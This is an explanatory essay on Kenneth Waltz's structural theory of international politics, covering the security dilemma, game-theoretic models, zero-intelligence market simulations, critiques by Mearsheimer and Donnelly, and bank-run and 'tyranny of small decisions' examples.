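# Structural explanations of international outcomes: when changing a few actors does not change the result

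## What is a structural explanation of international politics?

A structural explanation of international politics accounts for what happens among states, above all the recurrence of war, by how states stand in relation to one another rather than by what each state is like. One explanation of an arms race between two neighbours is that an aggressive leader came to power in one country, wanted the other's territory and built an army to seize it, so the other country armed to defend itself. On this account, the race would stop if the leader were removed. A structural explanation of the same race needs no aggressor. Both states are content with what they have, but there is no government above them to prevent or punish an attack, and neither can know what the other will want in ten years. Each buys weapons to be safe, sees the other's weapons and buys more, and the race continues whatever the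 leaders' temperaments.

### Three images of the causes of war

In *Man, the State, and War*, the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz (1959) identified three groups of answers that philosophers and statesmen had given to the question of where the major causes of war lie. He called these groups "images" because, as he explained in a later preface, each is a way of picturing the world that filters out some things to concentrate on others.

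The first image places the causes of war in human nature and behaviour: selfishness, misdirected aggression and stupidity. St Augustine and Spinoza held versions of this view, and its remedy is to improve people. The second image places the causes inside states. Richard Cobden, the English free-trade campaigner, said at Leeds in 1849 that the danger of war came from the despotisms of Russia and Austria, and that a self-governing people such as the English would check any government that wanted to fight. A few years later England went to war with Russia without having been attacked, and Cobden eventually lost his seat in Parliament for opposing the war. The second image's remedy is to improve states, though liberals and socialists disagreed about which kind of state was better.

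The third image places the causes in the system of states. Many sovereign states exist, no one can enforce law among them, and each judges its own grievances. Waltz wrote that "in anarchy there is no automatic harmony." Any state may use force at any time, so all must be ready to meet force or suffer for their weakness.

People who held different images drew different lessons from the same war. Most English liberals blamed the First World War on the militarist and authoritarian character of the German state. Goldsworthy Lowes Dickinson, himself a liberal, replied that no single state was guilty, because the international system often forced leaders to act with little regard for ordinary morality. Both liberals and socialists attacked him for this view. The two sides had the same facts, but Waltz concluded that studying them more closely would not settle the dispute, because each side selected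 facts according to the image it already held. He therefore set out to examine the images themselves. This is a reasonable way to begin, though it leaves open what evidence would count against the third image.

For the third image, Waltz relied mainly on Jean-Jacques Rousseau, particularly his story of the stag hunt. Five men who have barely learned to speak meet when all of them are hungry. A fifth of a stag will satisfy each man, so they agree to trap one together. A hare will also satisfy one man, and when a hare comes within reach, one of the five grabs it. He eats, the stag escapes through the gap he has left, and the other four go hungry.

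Rousseau, on Waltz's reading, saw that reason gives the hunter grounds both to stay at his post and to chase the hare, whereas Spinoza would have blamed the man's weak reason. The hunter will do better in the long run if the group learns that cooperation pays. But if he lets the hare go, the next man may leave his post to chase it, and he will have been loyal for nothing. For the hunt to succeed, all five must see their interest in the same way, choose the same method, agree at once on what to do when a hare turns up, and trust one another to stay put. The difficulty lies in the situation as much as in the men. States face a similar difficulty, since a state that would prefer peace may still attack a neighbour now for fear that the neighbour will attack later at a better moment.

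In Waltz's account, the structure of the state system explains why wars keep happening, but not why any particular war broke out. He compared the system to law enforcement. Wanting a million dollars does not make a person rob a bank, and some people will never rob one however easy it becomes. But if the police grow weaker, robberies will increase, and one can predict this without knowing who the robbers will be. He called the absence of a restraining power a permissive cause of war. The immediate causes, which explain why one state attacked another in a given year, lie in the first two images: the people in charge, the type of government, and the history between the two countries.

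### From human motives to the arrangement of states

As Waltz later said, the third image was not yet a theory. He supplied one twenty years afterwards in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), against the background of an older school, realism. Realists hold that power and interest govern relations among states more than law or ideals do. The leading realist in postwar America was Hans Morgenthau. According to Keohane (1986), in *Neorealism and World Politics*, Morgenthau explained the struggle for power partly by the logic of competition and partly by a limitless human lust for power.

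Waltz partly agreed with Morgenthau. In *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, he granted that Morgenthau had seen how people who want the same scarce goods, with no one to arbitrate, will struggle for power even if none of them is evil. But Morgenthau kept returning to the desire for power as the deeper cause. Waltz's theory doesn't need that desire, because it holds that states will compete even if they all want only to be safe.

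Waltz also changed how realism treats power and causation. Morgenthau treated power as an end in itself, whereas Waltz treated it as a means that a state can have too little or too much of, because a weak state invites attack and a very strong one prompts others to arm and combine against it. Waltz thought that in a crisis, states care most about security. In the older realism, causes run one way, from individuals and states to outcomes. In Waltz's version, called structural realism or neorealism, the arrangement of states also affects the states themselves and the outcomes of their interactions.

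One argument against explaining war by human nature is that human nature is supposed to be constant, while war is more frequent in some periods than in others. Waltz made this objection in 1959, and Keohane later repeated it. The absence of world government is also constant, so the same objection would apply to the third image if Waltz's definition of structure did not include something that varies.

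In this theory, a system consists of interacting units, which in world politics are states. Structure is how the units are arranged, and three things define it. The first is the ordering principle, which is either hierarchy or anarchy. In a hierarchy, some units have authority over others, as a national government has over its provinces and citizens. Anarchy is the absence of a government above the units. Each unit must then provide for its own survival because it can rely on no one else to do so, a condition called self-help. Anarchy in this sense is not chaos, since states without a common government trade, sign treaties and may go for decades without fighting.

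The second element is the functions of the units. Inside a country, courts, ministries and armies do different jobs. States under anarchy all do much the same jobs, each taxing, policing and defending its own territory, so Waltz dropped this element from his account of international politics. The third element is the distribution of capabilities, meaning how much power each state has compared with the rest, and this is the part that changes. Its usual measure is polarity, the number of great powers. A bipolar system has two and a multipolar system has more.

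The definition leaves out everything else, including constitutions, ideologies, the characters of leaders and the friendships or quarrels between particular states. Keohane quotes Waltz's phrase for the result, "a positional picture", which shows where states stand and almost nothing of what they are. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Waltz* compares the method with that of Hobbes, who also drew sweeping conclusions from very few premises. It recommends testing such a theory by asking whether the conclusions follow from the premises and whether the premises are as widely true as the theorist supposes.

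Waltz borrowed the method from economics. An economist can predict that prices will tend to be lower where many firms compete than where one has a monopoly, without knowing whether the owners are greedy or generous. Waltz proposed to treat states the same way, setting aside their individual characteristics and asking what pressures their position puts on them. He thought these pressures work through competition and through states learning to behave as their rivals do. Such a theory leads us to expect different states in similar positions to act alike, but it does not explain how a particular government will respond, just as a theory of markets does not explain how a particular company runs its affairs.

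Two cases show how polarity can explain outcomes. In 1914 the great powers of Europe were divided into two closely balanced alliances. Germany would have been alone in the middle of the continent if Austria-Hungary had collapsed, so when Austria-Hungary went to war, Germany had to follow. In 1956 Britain and France attacked Egypt over the Suez Canal and presented their American ally with an accomplished fact, much as Austria-Hungary had done to Germany. The United States refused to support them and put heavy financial pressure on Britain. Waltz argued that the United States could offend its allies because, in a world of two great powers, its safety depended on them far less than theirs depended on it.

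Waltz argued from such comparisons that bipolar systems are safer. When there are several great powers, it is often unclear who threatens whom and who will respond, so states miscalculate. After the Cold War, Waltz (2000) added that competition among several powers is more complicated because they are less certain of one another's strength. With two great powers the danger is overreaction, which he judged less dangerous than miscalculation because it leads at worst to some unnecessary weapons and perhaps some limited wars. The contrast between 1914 and 1956 is suggestive, but it rests on two cases that differed in many ways besides the number of great powers, including the existence of nuclear weapons.

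### The security dilemma

The arms race between two contented neighbours is an instance of the security dilemma, in which what one state does to be safe makes others less safe. Waltz took the idea from the political scientist John Herz, who had written about it in 1950. A state without a protector builds up its forces purely for defence. Its neighbour can see the forces but not their purpose, so it arms in reply. The first state takes the reply as proof that it was right to worry. Alliances can grow in the same way. When one alliance recruits a new member for its own protection, it endangers the opposing alliance, which then takes countermeasures. None of these states need be hostile at the start, though they very likely will be after some years.

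Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, identified two conditions that ease the dilemma. The first is that defence has the advantage over attack, so a state can protect itself without threatening its neighbour much. The second is that defensive forces look different from offensive ones, so a state that wants only safety can show this by what it buys. Since each condition can be present or absent, there are four possible worlds, and the most dangerous is the one in which attack has the advantage and offensive and defensive forces look alike. Geography and technology determine which world states are in, so two pairs of neighbours can live under the same anarchy with one pair fairly relaxed and the other close to war.

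### Two games

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can describe the problem compactly. Suppose two states each decide whether to hold back or arm. In the tables below, 4 is a state's best result and 1 is its worst, and the first number in each cell is State A's.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each state likes best to be armed while the other is not:

| Prisoner's dilemma | State B holds back | State B arms |
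|---|---|---|
| **State A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **State A arms** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by arming and 3 by holding back. If B arms, A gets 2 by arming and 1 by holding back. A does better by arming in both cases, and the same is true for B, so both arm and each gets 2 instead of the 3 each would get if both held back. This outcome is an equilibrium, which W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory* defines as an outcome where each side is making its best response to the other and so has no incentive to change.

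In an assurance game, each state likes best that neither should arm:

| Assurance game | State B holds back | State B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **State A holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **State A arms** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Now A does better to hold back if B holds back, and to arm if B arms. There are two equilibria, one in which both hold back and one in which both arm. Which one the states reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

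In an assurance game, a state that visibly holds back first gives its rival a reason to do the same, because the best reply to restraint is restraint. It gives no such reason in a prisoner's dilemma, where the rival gets its best result by not holding back when the other state does.

Game theorists usually class the stag hunt with the second table, and Wikipedia's *Stag hunt* distinguishes it from the prisoner's dilemma by its two equilibria. Waltz's version fits the second table less well because it is close to the prisoner's dilemma. In it, a hare fills a hungry man as well as a fifth of a stag would, and the hare is within reach while the stag has not been caught. A hunter who thinks only of his next meal therefore has reason to take the hare even if he trusts his companions. The story becomes an assurance game if he values the stag more than the hare or cares about future hunts.

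Real rivalries are even harder to match to one of these games, because the tables show two players who each choose once, whereas states choose repeatedly, watch one another and make agreements. *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, a 1983 article, argues that both games are usually inadequate models of conflict under anarchy, and that better models would deal with how states enforce their agreements. The payoffs in the tables can also change. Jervis argued that even in a prisoner's dilemma, cooperation becomes more likely when a state loses little by being exploited and gains little by exploiting others, when mutual restraint greatly benefits both sides and mutual arming greatly harms them, and when each side expects the other to cooperate.

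## Why did Waltz think outcomes cannot be read off from what states want?

Waltz classified explanations of war in *Man, the State, and War*. In chapter 4 of *Theory of International Politics*, he argued that one class of them, which he called reductionist, must fall short. A reductionist theory explains international outcomes by the attributes and interactions of states, or of people and groups inside them. A systemic theory places some of the causes in the structure of the system. The first and second images are both reductionist. So is Lenin's account of imperialism, in which capitalists run out of profitable investments at home, their governments compete for colonies, and the competition ends in war. Theories about how states bargain with one another, threaten one another and form alliances are also reductionist, because they still explain outcomes by what states do.

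### From "he is a troublemaker" to "he makes trouble"

Waltz pointed out that "he makes trouble" does not follow from "he is a troublemaker" whenever what happens depends on a person's situation as well as his character. A troublemaker in a room full of policemen may make no trouble, and many peacemakers have failed to make peace. Henry Kissinger had argued as a scholar, before he became US Secretary of State, that an international order is stable when all the major powers accept it as legitimate and unstable when a revolutionary power rejects it. Waltz thought this made the same mistake of inferring outcomes from character. A revolutionary power with strong neighbours may have to keep quiet, while powers that accept the existing order can still arm against each other out of fear.

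The argument so far shows only that knowing what states want might not be enough. To show that it isn't, Waltz turned to history, where he found similar outcomes recurring even as the states involved changed. John Ruggie's *Continuity and Transformation in the World Polity* quotes his central claim: "similarity of outcomes prevails despite changes in the agents that produce them." In his 1986 reply to critics, in a volume edited by Keohane, Waltz gave the examples of China in the age of the warring states, the India of the ancient writer Kautilya, the Greek and Italian city-states, and modern Europe. Their governments, economies and beliefs had little in common, yet rulers in each place practised balance-of-power politics in much the same way.

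If the causes of these outcomes lay entirely inside states, large changes in states should have produced large changes in outcomes. States changed greatly, but the outcomes changed much less. Some of the causes must therefore lie in something that stayed the same, which Waltz thought was anarchy.

Waltz also noted that great powers have fought more wars over the centuries than minor states, and he thought a state's rank predicted this better than its attributes. The English historian A. J. P. Taylor had expected Germany to make another bid for European supremacy after 1945. By 1976 Taylor admitted that he had been wrong and concluded that the Germans had changed their national character. Waltz replied that the main change was in Germany's position, since it was no longer a great power and two much stronger states now dominated world politics. The German case can't show which explanation is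 right, because defeat, occupation, partition and a new constitution all came within a few years of one another.

The argument from recurrence also has a gap, because it rules out causes that vary from state to state but not causes that all states share. All states hold territory, keep armed forces and are run by human beings. To show that the constant cause is anarchy, Waltz needs a comparison with a setting where people are the same but anarchy is absent, such as life inside a well-governed country. Waltz knew this comparison was imperfect, and noted that the most destructive wars of the century after Napoleon took place within states, among them the Taiping Rebellion in China and the American Civil War.

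### How a structure can be a cause

Waltz wrote that agents act and systems as wholes do not. A structure has its effects indirectly, by changing what happens to those who act in one way rather than another. For example, no single farmer sets the price of wheat. All farmers help to determine it by selling, but each has to take it as given, and one who asks for more than the going price sells nothing. Similarly, each state's weapons are part of the danger that every other state has to deal with.

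Waltz named two mechanisms through which a system's structure affects how its members behave, socialization and competition. He illustrated socialization with George and Martha, the married couple in Edward Albee's play *Who's Afraid of Virginia Woolf?* Each provokes and answers the other, but their quarrel also becomes a game with its own tone and rules, which neither of them designed or can easily leave. Larger groups shape their members through praise, ridicule and expectation, until people who began very differently behave rather alike.

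His example from world politics was the Soviet Union. The Bolsheviks came to power preaching world revolution and despising diplomacy. Trotsky, the first Soviet foreign minister, said he would issue some proclamations and then close up shop. Within a few years the new state needed trade and partners. Lenin told a later foreign minister, Georgy Chicherin, to avoid big words at the Genoa conference of 1922. Chicherin, who dressed and behaved like a traditional diplomat, reached an agreement with Germany.

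Competition works through success and failure, and does not depend on anyone's approval or disapproval. Waltz (1996), in *International Politics Is Not Foreign Policy*, used the example of a better mousetrap. Its inventor attracts customers, and soon everyone who catches mice has the same device. Similarly, after Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1870–71, other continental powers copied its general staff and its methods of raising an army, whatever they thought of Prussia. In practice, competition and social pressure work together. The Bolsheviks, for example, learned diplomatic manners partly because isolation was dangerous.

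### What the theory covers and what it leaves out

Waltz claimed that a structural theory can explain why certain patterns continue, what range of outcomes to expect, and how that range shifts when the number of great powers changes. It can explain why coalitions tend to form against very strong states, even if no member cares about balance as such. It does not explain particular wars, which the third image did not explain either, or why states in similar positions adopt different policies. Explaining those requires a theory of foreign policy, which deals with governments and domestic politics. When the political scientist Colin Elman asked whether theories like Waltz's could also serve as theories of foreign policy, Waltz answered that his could not.

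Waltz did think the theory could sometimes predict what a single state would do, when one can say how any state in that position would act. China's entry into the Korean War in 1950 surprised General MacArthur, who commanded the opposing forces. Waltz argued that almost any Chinese government able to fight would have done the same once a great power's army approached its border. He also thought realists would have foreseen the break-up of the wartime alliance after 1945, which President Roosevelt had not expected. But in 1996 he wrote that a theory of international politics can explain a state's behaviour only when external pressures outweigh the state's internal disposition, and that this seldom happens.

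Waltz's best-known qualification, from his 1986 reply in Keohane's volume, is that structures "shape and shove." They do not determine what states do or what results, because causes inside states also matter and a skilful leader can resist the pressure. His example was Bismarck, who unified Germany through three short wars and shifted the European balance of power without setting off a general war. In 1879 Bismarck made a long-term alliance with Austria-Hungary. According to the theory, a counter-alliance should have followed, but France and Russia did not conclude theirs until 1894, four years after Bismarck fell from power.

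Nuclear weapons are a change in the units by Waltz's definition of structure. Yet he believed they had made war among the great powers much less likely, an effect so large that one would normally expect it only from a change in structure. He also believed that bipolarity promoted peace, and he conceded that no one could be sure which cause was stronger. These qualifications make the theory more believable but also harder to refute, because its defenders can attribute a missing counter-alliance to Bismarck's exceptional skill and a missing war to nuclear weapons.

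### Markets with unthinking traders

Waltz borrowed his method from economists, who have shown more precisely how an arrangement can produce a result that no participant intends. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Armen Alchian (1950) observed that firms often can't know which decision will maximise profit. He asked readers to imagine thousands of motorists leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. An observer who knows which one can predict where cars will still be moving the next day without knowing the drivers' reasons. Similarly, firms that happen to make a profit survive in a market, and they look as though they had calculated how to make it.

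In *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory*, Gary Becker (1962) explained the law of demand without relying on elimination. Suppose a shopper with $100 divides it at random between bread and everything else. At $1 a loaf she may buy anything from 0 to 100 loaves, and on average she buys 50. If the price doubles, she can afford at most 50, and the average falls to 25. A crowd of such shoppers therefore buys less of a good when its price rises, as the law predicts, though none of them is trying to economise. Ladley, reviewing this line of research, describes the market in Becker's model as creating rationality at the level of the system. He adds that the model was hard to extend by mathematics alone and that progress came with computer simulation.

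The economists Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder published the best-known simulation in 1993. They used a continuous double auction, the format of most stock exchanges, in which buyers can bid and sellers can ask at any moment and a trade happens when a bid meets an ask. Each market had 12 traders. Every buyer had a private value for the good, and every seller had a private cost. *Parameterised-Response Zero-Intelligence Traders* (2021) recounts that Gode and Sunder compared three kinds of trader. The human traders were graduate students of business. The "unconstrained" computer traders named random prices, even ones that would lose them money. The "constrained" computer traders also named random prices, but buyers could not bid above their private value and sellers could not ask below their cost.

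Gode and Sunder ran five markets with different supply and demand and measured allocative efficiency, the share of the possible gains from trade that the traders obtained. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (2009) reproduces their results, in which the unconstrained traders averaged 90.0 per cent efficiency in two of the markets and 86.0, 76.7 and 48.8 per cent in the others. The constrained traders came close to 100 per cent and were almost indistinguishable from the human traders. The rule against losses therefore produced nearly all the improvement that one might have credited to intelligence and the desire for profit.

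Under the rule, a trade can happen only if the buyer values the good at more than it costs the seller to supply, so every trade produces a gain. The rule also means that buyers with high values tend to trade early, as efficiency requires, even though none of them has a strategy. If one buyer values the good at 100 and another at 60, and each bids at random between zero and her own value, the first will bid higher seven times in ten.

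Later work has narrowed the result. According to *Fools Rush In* (2019), the economist and computer scientist Dave Cliff showed in 1997 that it holds only when supply and demand are roughly symmetric. When the supply curve is flat, for example, random traders fall well short of human ones. Even in the original markets, the random traders' prices fluctuated more than the students' did, and their individual profits were further from the levels that theory predicts. Sunder (2023), in *The importance of structural rationality*, concludes more cautiously that certain important market outcomes are robust, while others depend on how intelligent the traders are. Data from the London Stock Exchange provide some support. Farmer, Patelli and Zovko (2005), in *The predictive power of zero intelligence in financial markets*, found that a model of random orders accounted for 96 per cent of the variation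 among stocks there in the gap between the best buying and selling prices.

These results show that Waltz's idea is coherent, because an arrangement can fix an overall outcome while leaving open who gains and who loses. Waltz similarly said that structure explains recurrent patterns but not particular policies. However, the results don't show that states are in such an arrangement. The auction works because the software rejects every losing bid before it can do any harm. Under anarchy, nobody screens governments' choices this way, so a government can make a ruinous one.

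### How alike are the outcomes?

The argument from recurrence depends on how one describes what recurs. "States went on fighting wars" is true of both ancient China and modern Europe, but counting the wars gives a different impression. Mearsheimer (2009), in *Reckless States and Realism*, notes that Europe had several great powers throughout the century from 1815 to 1914, and that they fought only four wars among themselves, none nearly as deadly as either world war. They fought none from 1815 to 1853 or from 1871 to 1914. Europe still had several great powers between 1914 and 1945, when it fought the two worst wars in its history. The number of deaths differed enormously between the two periods, although the ordering principle and the kind of polarity were the same.

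Waltz's defenders answer that critics expect the theory to do something it was not designed to do. Jackson argues in *Analyticism* that most of the debate since 1979 has been an effort to undo what Waltz did, by adding leaders' perceptions, domestic politics and much else to a deliberately spare theory so that it would yield exact predictions about individual states. Waltz said that we learn "a small number of big and important things" from structures.

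According to an essay on E-International Relations, Adam Humphreys objected that a theory that offers only a range of outcomes is hard to test. He concluded that Waltz's theory is more useful as a guide to the conditions states face than as a source of hypotheses. Waltz conceded that it is impossible to state precisely when coalitions will change. He recommended a variety of demanding tests, because he thought evidence that was unlikely beforehand should raise confidence the most.

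The recurrence of war over the millennia is good evidence that war remains possible under anarchy whatever states are like, but poor evidence that changes in states cannot make it rarer. Similarly, people die in every population, yet medicine lowers death rates. Waltz's own view of nuclear weapons implies that changes in states can reduce the frequency of war. Whether democracy has also made war rarer is a separate dispute.

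### Do states fail often enough?

Competition can shape states only if failure harms them. Badly run firms go bankrupt, but states seldom disappear, so Keohane doubted that selection could affect them much.

Until the 2000s nobody had examined that rate systematically. Fazal, in *State Death*, found that about half the countries on a map of 1816 no longer exist, although disappearances have become rare since 1945. The count depends on which polities qualify as states, and a list that omits states which vanished early makes state death look rarer than it was. The standard list, from the Correlates of War project, left out some small states, and Fazal, in *State Membership in the International System*, describes searching British and French archives for the treaties that would justify adding them. *Introducing the International System(s) Dataset (ISD), 1816-2011* uses broader criteria and counts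 363 states over the whole period. The number was 134 in 1816, fell steeply in the middle of the nineteenth century through conquest, accession and unification, reached its lowest point in 1912, and has grown since 1945.

The objection is therefore weaker for the nineteenth century than it first appears, but the reason states die is a bigger problem for Waltz. Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, argues that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, are especially likely to die. Each rival fears that the other will seize the buffer and gain strength and a better position, and neither can credibly promise to leave it alone. Poland, which its neighbours had partitioned out of existence by 1795, is an earlier example.

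This is a structural explanation in a broad sense, because it depends on where a state lies and who its neighbours are. But it doesn't show that competition favours prudent behaviour. For that, prudent states would have to survive more often than reckless ones, and a buffer state may behave prudently and still be taken over. States also can't copy a safer location the way they can copy a successful army.

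Waltz replied that selection does not require states to die out. In industries with a few large firms, most firms survive, but their fortunes rise and fall, and the market still rewards some and penalises others. Countries likewise gain and lose great-power status even if they survive. He wrote that a state may behave as it pleases but will fare badly if some of its rivals make reasonably intelligent decisions. He accepted that selection works less well among a few large firms than among many small ones, so one needs to know more about each firm and can predict less from the market alone.

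Fazal links the rarity of conquest since 1945 to a norm against it, and warns that violent state death could become common again if the norm erodes. If she is right, how severely states suffer for failure depends partly on a shared rule. This is a further difficulty for Waltz, whose definition of structure does not include shared rules.

### Is the structure a thing apart from the states?

Jack Donnelly, a scholar of international relations, argues in *Structural Theory* (2023) that Waltz turned structure into a thing that exerts force on states from outside. In Donnelly's view, this treats states as independent actors constrained by their environment, when a systemic theory should treat them as parts of a whole. He considers Waltz's approach still analytic, meaning that it breaks the world into separate pieces and studies how they affect one another, which is what Waltz criticized reductionist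 theories for doing.

In the opening chapter of the same book, *Systems and Relations*, Donnelly describes his alternative. A system is a bounded set of components of particular types, arranged and operating in definite ways, that produces some results the components would not produce separately. Diamond and graphite are both carbon, and they differ because their atoms are arranged differently, though the arrangement does not push the atoms about. In social systems, what the parts are also depends partly on their place in the whole. A government, for example, is sovereign partly because other governments treat it as sovereign.

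Waltz answered a similar charge from another critic, Richard Ashley, by saying that structure is not independent of states but constantly interacts with them. This doesn't really answer Donnelly's point, because only separate things can interact. A better defence is to read "the structure" as shorthand for the pressure on any one state from everything the other states have and might do. That pressure is external to each state, though not to all of them together, in the same sense that the wheat price is external to each farmer. This reading preserves Waltz's mechanisms and the claim that one state's intentions don't settle the outcome.

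Donnelly's criticism applies more to where states' intentions come from. Waltz assumed, for the purposes of theory, that states want above all to survive, and reasoned from there. If the system also helps to shape what states are and what they want, their aims are not a fixed starting point, and a change in how states treat one another could change those aims.

### Does the theory need sensible states?

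Waltz did not assume that states are rational, though many readers suppose he did. He thought foreign policy was too complicated for anyone to expect precisely calculated decisions from political leaders, so he relied on selection instead. Mearsheimer, himself a realist, thinks this choice damages the theory.

Mearsheimer's main argument is that international outcomes result largely from what the great powers do, so if great powers often act foolishly, a theory that cannot predict their behaviour is unlikely to predict outcomes. Waltz expects threatened states to combine against an aggressor, but foolish states may fail to notice the threat, respond late, or join the aggressor for a share of the spoils. Britain, France, the Soviet Union and the United States did not balance effectively against Germany in the 1930s. A coalition did eventually defeat Hitler, but Mearsheimer points out that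 he came close to forcing the Soviet Union out of the war in 1941. Mearsheimer also cites three cases, collected by the political scientist Stephen Van Evera, in which no effective coalition formed and one state came to dominate its region: ancient Rome, China under the Ch'in, and the nineteenth-century United States in the Americas.

Mearsheimer also argues that Germany acted foolishly in both world wars by Waltz's own reasoning, since Waltz believed that wars of conquest rarely benefit the aggressor. In that case, German domestic politics or deluded leaders, rather than the number of great powers, would seem to explain the wars. And if reckless states are common, a sensible state can't rely on others to help contain them. It has reason to seek a large margin of power, and perhaps even to start a preventive war, which would make the world more dangerous than the one Waltz described. Mearsheimer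 concludes that Waltz's theory works best as advice about how states should behave.

His step from unpredictable behaviour to unpredictable outcomes is mistaken as a general principle. Gode and Sunder's traders were individually unpredictable, yet their markets came close to full efficiency when the traders were barred from making losing bids. Without that constraint, efficiency dropped, in one market to less than half. States are also free to make losing choices, and they are punished only after the damage is done.

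Waltz had addressed rationality long before Mearsheimer wrote, in his 1986 reply to Keohane. He said that he and Keohane differed over it only in wording, and that the pressures of the system give most states enough reason to behave sensibly. He borrowed the phrase "sensitive to costs" from the scholar Shai Feldman and allowed that, for convenience, one could call this an assumption of rationality. If most great powers are sensitive to costs, Mearsheimer's objection is much weaker, though Waltz has then brought a modest form of rationality back into the theory. If they are not, a coalition against a would-be conqueror may form as late as it did against Hitler, or may never form, as in Van Evera's three cases.

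## Why would changing a few actors leave the result as it was?

When a structure produces results that nobody intends, the people inside it may still notice and work out why. In a short section of *Theory of International Politics* called "Structures and Strategies", Waltz asked whether they could then achieve their original goals by changing their behaviour. He answered that they often cannot, and he drew most of his examples from everyday life.

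### Hoarders, depositors, travellers and shopkeepers

When people expect a shortage of some good, they would do best as a group to buy less of it, which would slow the rise in price and spread the supply more evenly. But anyone who stocks up early avoids the higher prices and empty shelves, so everyone has a reason to do so. Waltz's second example is a run on a bank. A depositor may know that the bank will survive if few people withdraw their money and fail if many do. If she expects the others to withdraw theirs, it is still prudent for her to withdraw hers before they do.

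The next two examples involve no panic. Most people usually drive, because a car takes them where they want when they want, but they are glad of a train in bad weather. Most people usually shop at supermarkets for their larger stocks and lower prices, but sometimes they want the credit and home delivery that a corner shop offers. As a result, passenger trains and corner shops disappear, even if many customers would have paid something to keep them. Waltz wrote that more business would have saved them, but that he and the few others he might persuade could not have provided enough.

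Waltz's last example is Sunday trading. If some merchants sell on Sundays, others may have to do the same to stay competitive, even though most would prefer a six-day week. They can have that week only if a rule requires all of them to keep similar hours. Waltz concluded from this case that "the only remedy for a strong structural effect is a structural change."

### Three claims

Waltz did not number the steps of his argument, but one can set them out as follows.

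1. Each actor does what serves it best, given what it expects the others to do.
2. The unwanted result comes from what most of the actors do, so it continues if one of them behaves differently.
3. An actor that holds back while the others carry on loses by doing so.
4. Steps 2 and 3 are true because of how the actors are arranged, whatever their characters and motives.
5. Therefore the result will last as long as the arrangement does, and only a change in the arrangement can end it.

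Waltz wrote that individuals who behave differently in such cases "hurt themselves without altering outcomes". This combines the claim that a lone reformer does not change the outcome (the no-effect claim) with the claim that they get hurt (the penalty claim). Either can be true without the other. A large oil producer that cuts its output may raise the world price and still lose money, while someone who buys from the corner shop out of loyalty has no effect and loses very little. The conclusion in step 5 is a third claim, the remedy claim, that only structural change will help.

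The remedy claim does not follow from the other two, which concern one actor who moves alone. Together, those two establish that the present result is an equilibrium. But the same arrangement may have another equilibrium that the actors could reach if enough of them moved together, and where they would then have reason to stay.

The economist Amartya Sen had already distinguished the two situations in *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount* (1967). His isolation paradox is a many-player prisoner's dilemma, in which even a unanimous agreement needs enforcement, while in his assurance problem, a many-player assurance game, players will cooperate without enforcement if they are confident that the others will too. Waltz's examples include both kinds.

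| Example | Does one reformer change the result? | Does one reformer lose? | Could the result change under the same arrangement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoarding | No | Yes, by paying more or going without | Yes, if only the fear of a shortage is causing it |
| Bank run | No, unless all the depositors are watching | Yes, possibly all her savings | Yes, if depositors regain confidence |
| Railway and corner shop | No | A little, through inconvenience | Only if many customers change their habits unprompted |
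| Sunday opening | No | Yes, though some shops lose more than others | Not while each shop gains by opening |

Hoarding can belong to either kind. If a harvest has failed, prices will rise whatever shoppers do, so each gains by buying early even if the others wait. If the warehouses are well stocked and only a rumour has emptied the shelves, a believable announcement may stop the buying.

### The railway at Ithaca

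Waltz borrowed the phrase he used for the railway and the corner shop, "the tyranny of small decisions", from the title of a 1966 paper by the American economist Alfred Kahn. Kahn taught at Cornell University in Ithaca, New York, where the loss of passenger trains suggested the idea to him. *A Closed Road* (Futility Closet, 2016) recounts that the railway was the only reliable way to reach Ithaca in all weather, but it was slow and uncomfortable, so people went by car, bus or air when they could. The company closed the line in May 1959 because it did not earn enough, which dismayed people even though most of them had mostly stopped using it.

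Each traveller decided only how to make one journey, and no single journey could endanger the line. The company had to decide once, permanently, whether to run trains at all, and it based that decision on the total number of journeys. Each choice of the car therefore also counted slightly towards ending the service, though the traveller assumed the train would still be there next time. Kahn concluded that a hundred customers can bring about a large change through their separate choices even though they might have voted against it if asked.

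Kahn also proposed a test, which was to suppose that each resident had asked himself how much he would pledge every year, in prepaid tickets, to keep the service. If that sum was more than he actually spent on fares, the market had to that extent failed to reflect what he wanted. Kahn believed that it was more, but his evidence was his own answer to the question. The test also ignores whether the pledges together would have covered the railway's losses. If they would not have, the residents regretted losing their trains but were unwilling to pledge enough to keep them running.

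The case supports the no-effect claim well but the penalty claim only weakly. A loyal passenger puts up with a slow journey, but nobody exploits her loyalty, whereas a state that disarms alone has to worry about what its neighbours will do. Waltz's remedy was for consumers to organise until they were roughly as large as the producers whose decisions affected them. He counted this as a structural change because it alters the distribution of capabilities. This remedy is mild because the travellers could have organised a subscription among themselves without any authority to compel them.

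### A bank run can also fail to happen

Four years after Waltz's book, the economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig modeled his second example in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (1983). Diamond explained the model with numbers in *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (2007).

Suppose a hundred people have $1 each. They can put it into an investment that returns $1 if they cash it in after one period and $2 if they wait for two. Twenty-five of them will need their money early, but nobody knows beforehand which ones, and nobody can check afterwards whether a person's need is real. A bank collects the $100, invests it, and promises $1.28 to anyone who withdraws early and about $1.81 to anyone who waits. If only the 25 withdraw early, the bank cashes in $32 of the investment to pay them. The other $68 doubles to $136, which gives the remaining 75 people about $1.81 each. Cautious people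 prefer this to investing on their own because they get $1.28 instead of $1 if they need the money early.

Now suppose that a depositor who doesn't need her money yet expects everyone else to withdraw. The bank can raise at most $100 in the first period, so it can pay $1.28 in full to only 78 people. She has about a 78 per cent chance of getting $1.28 if she joins the queue, and gets nothing if she waits. Waiting would leave her worse off without saving the bank, so both the no-effect claim and the penalty claim hold in a run.

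However, the same depositors with the same contract can also avoid a run. If each patient depositor expects the others to wait, she does better to wait too, because withdrawing early would get her $1.28 instead of $1.81. Only the depositors' expectations differ between the two cases. This contradicts Waltz's statement that changes in the intentions and actions of particular actors can't produce a better outcome while the structure stays the same.

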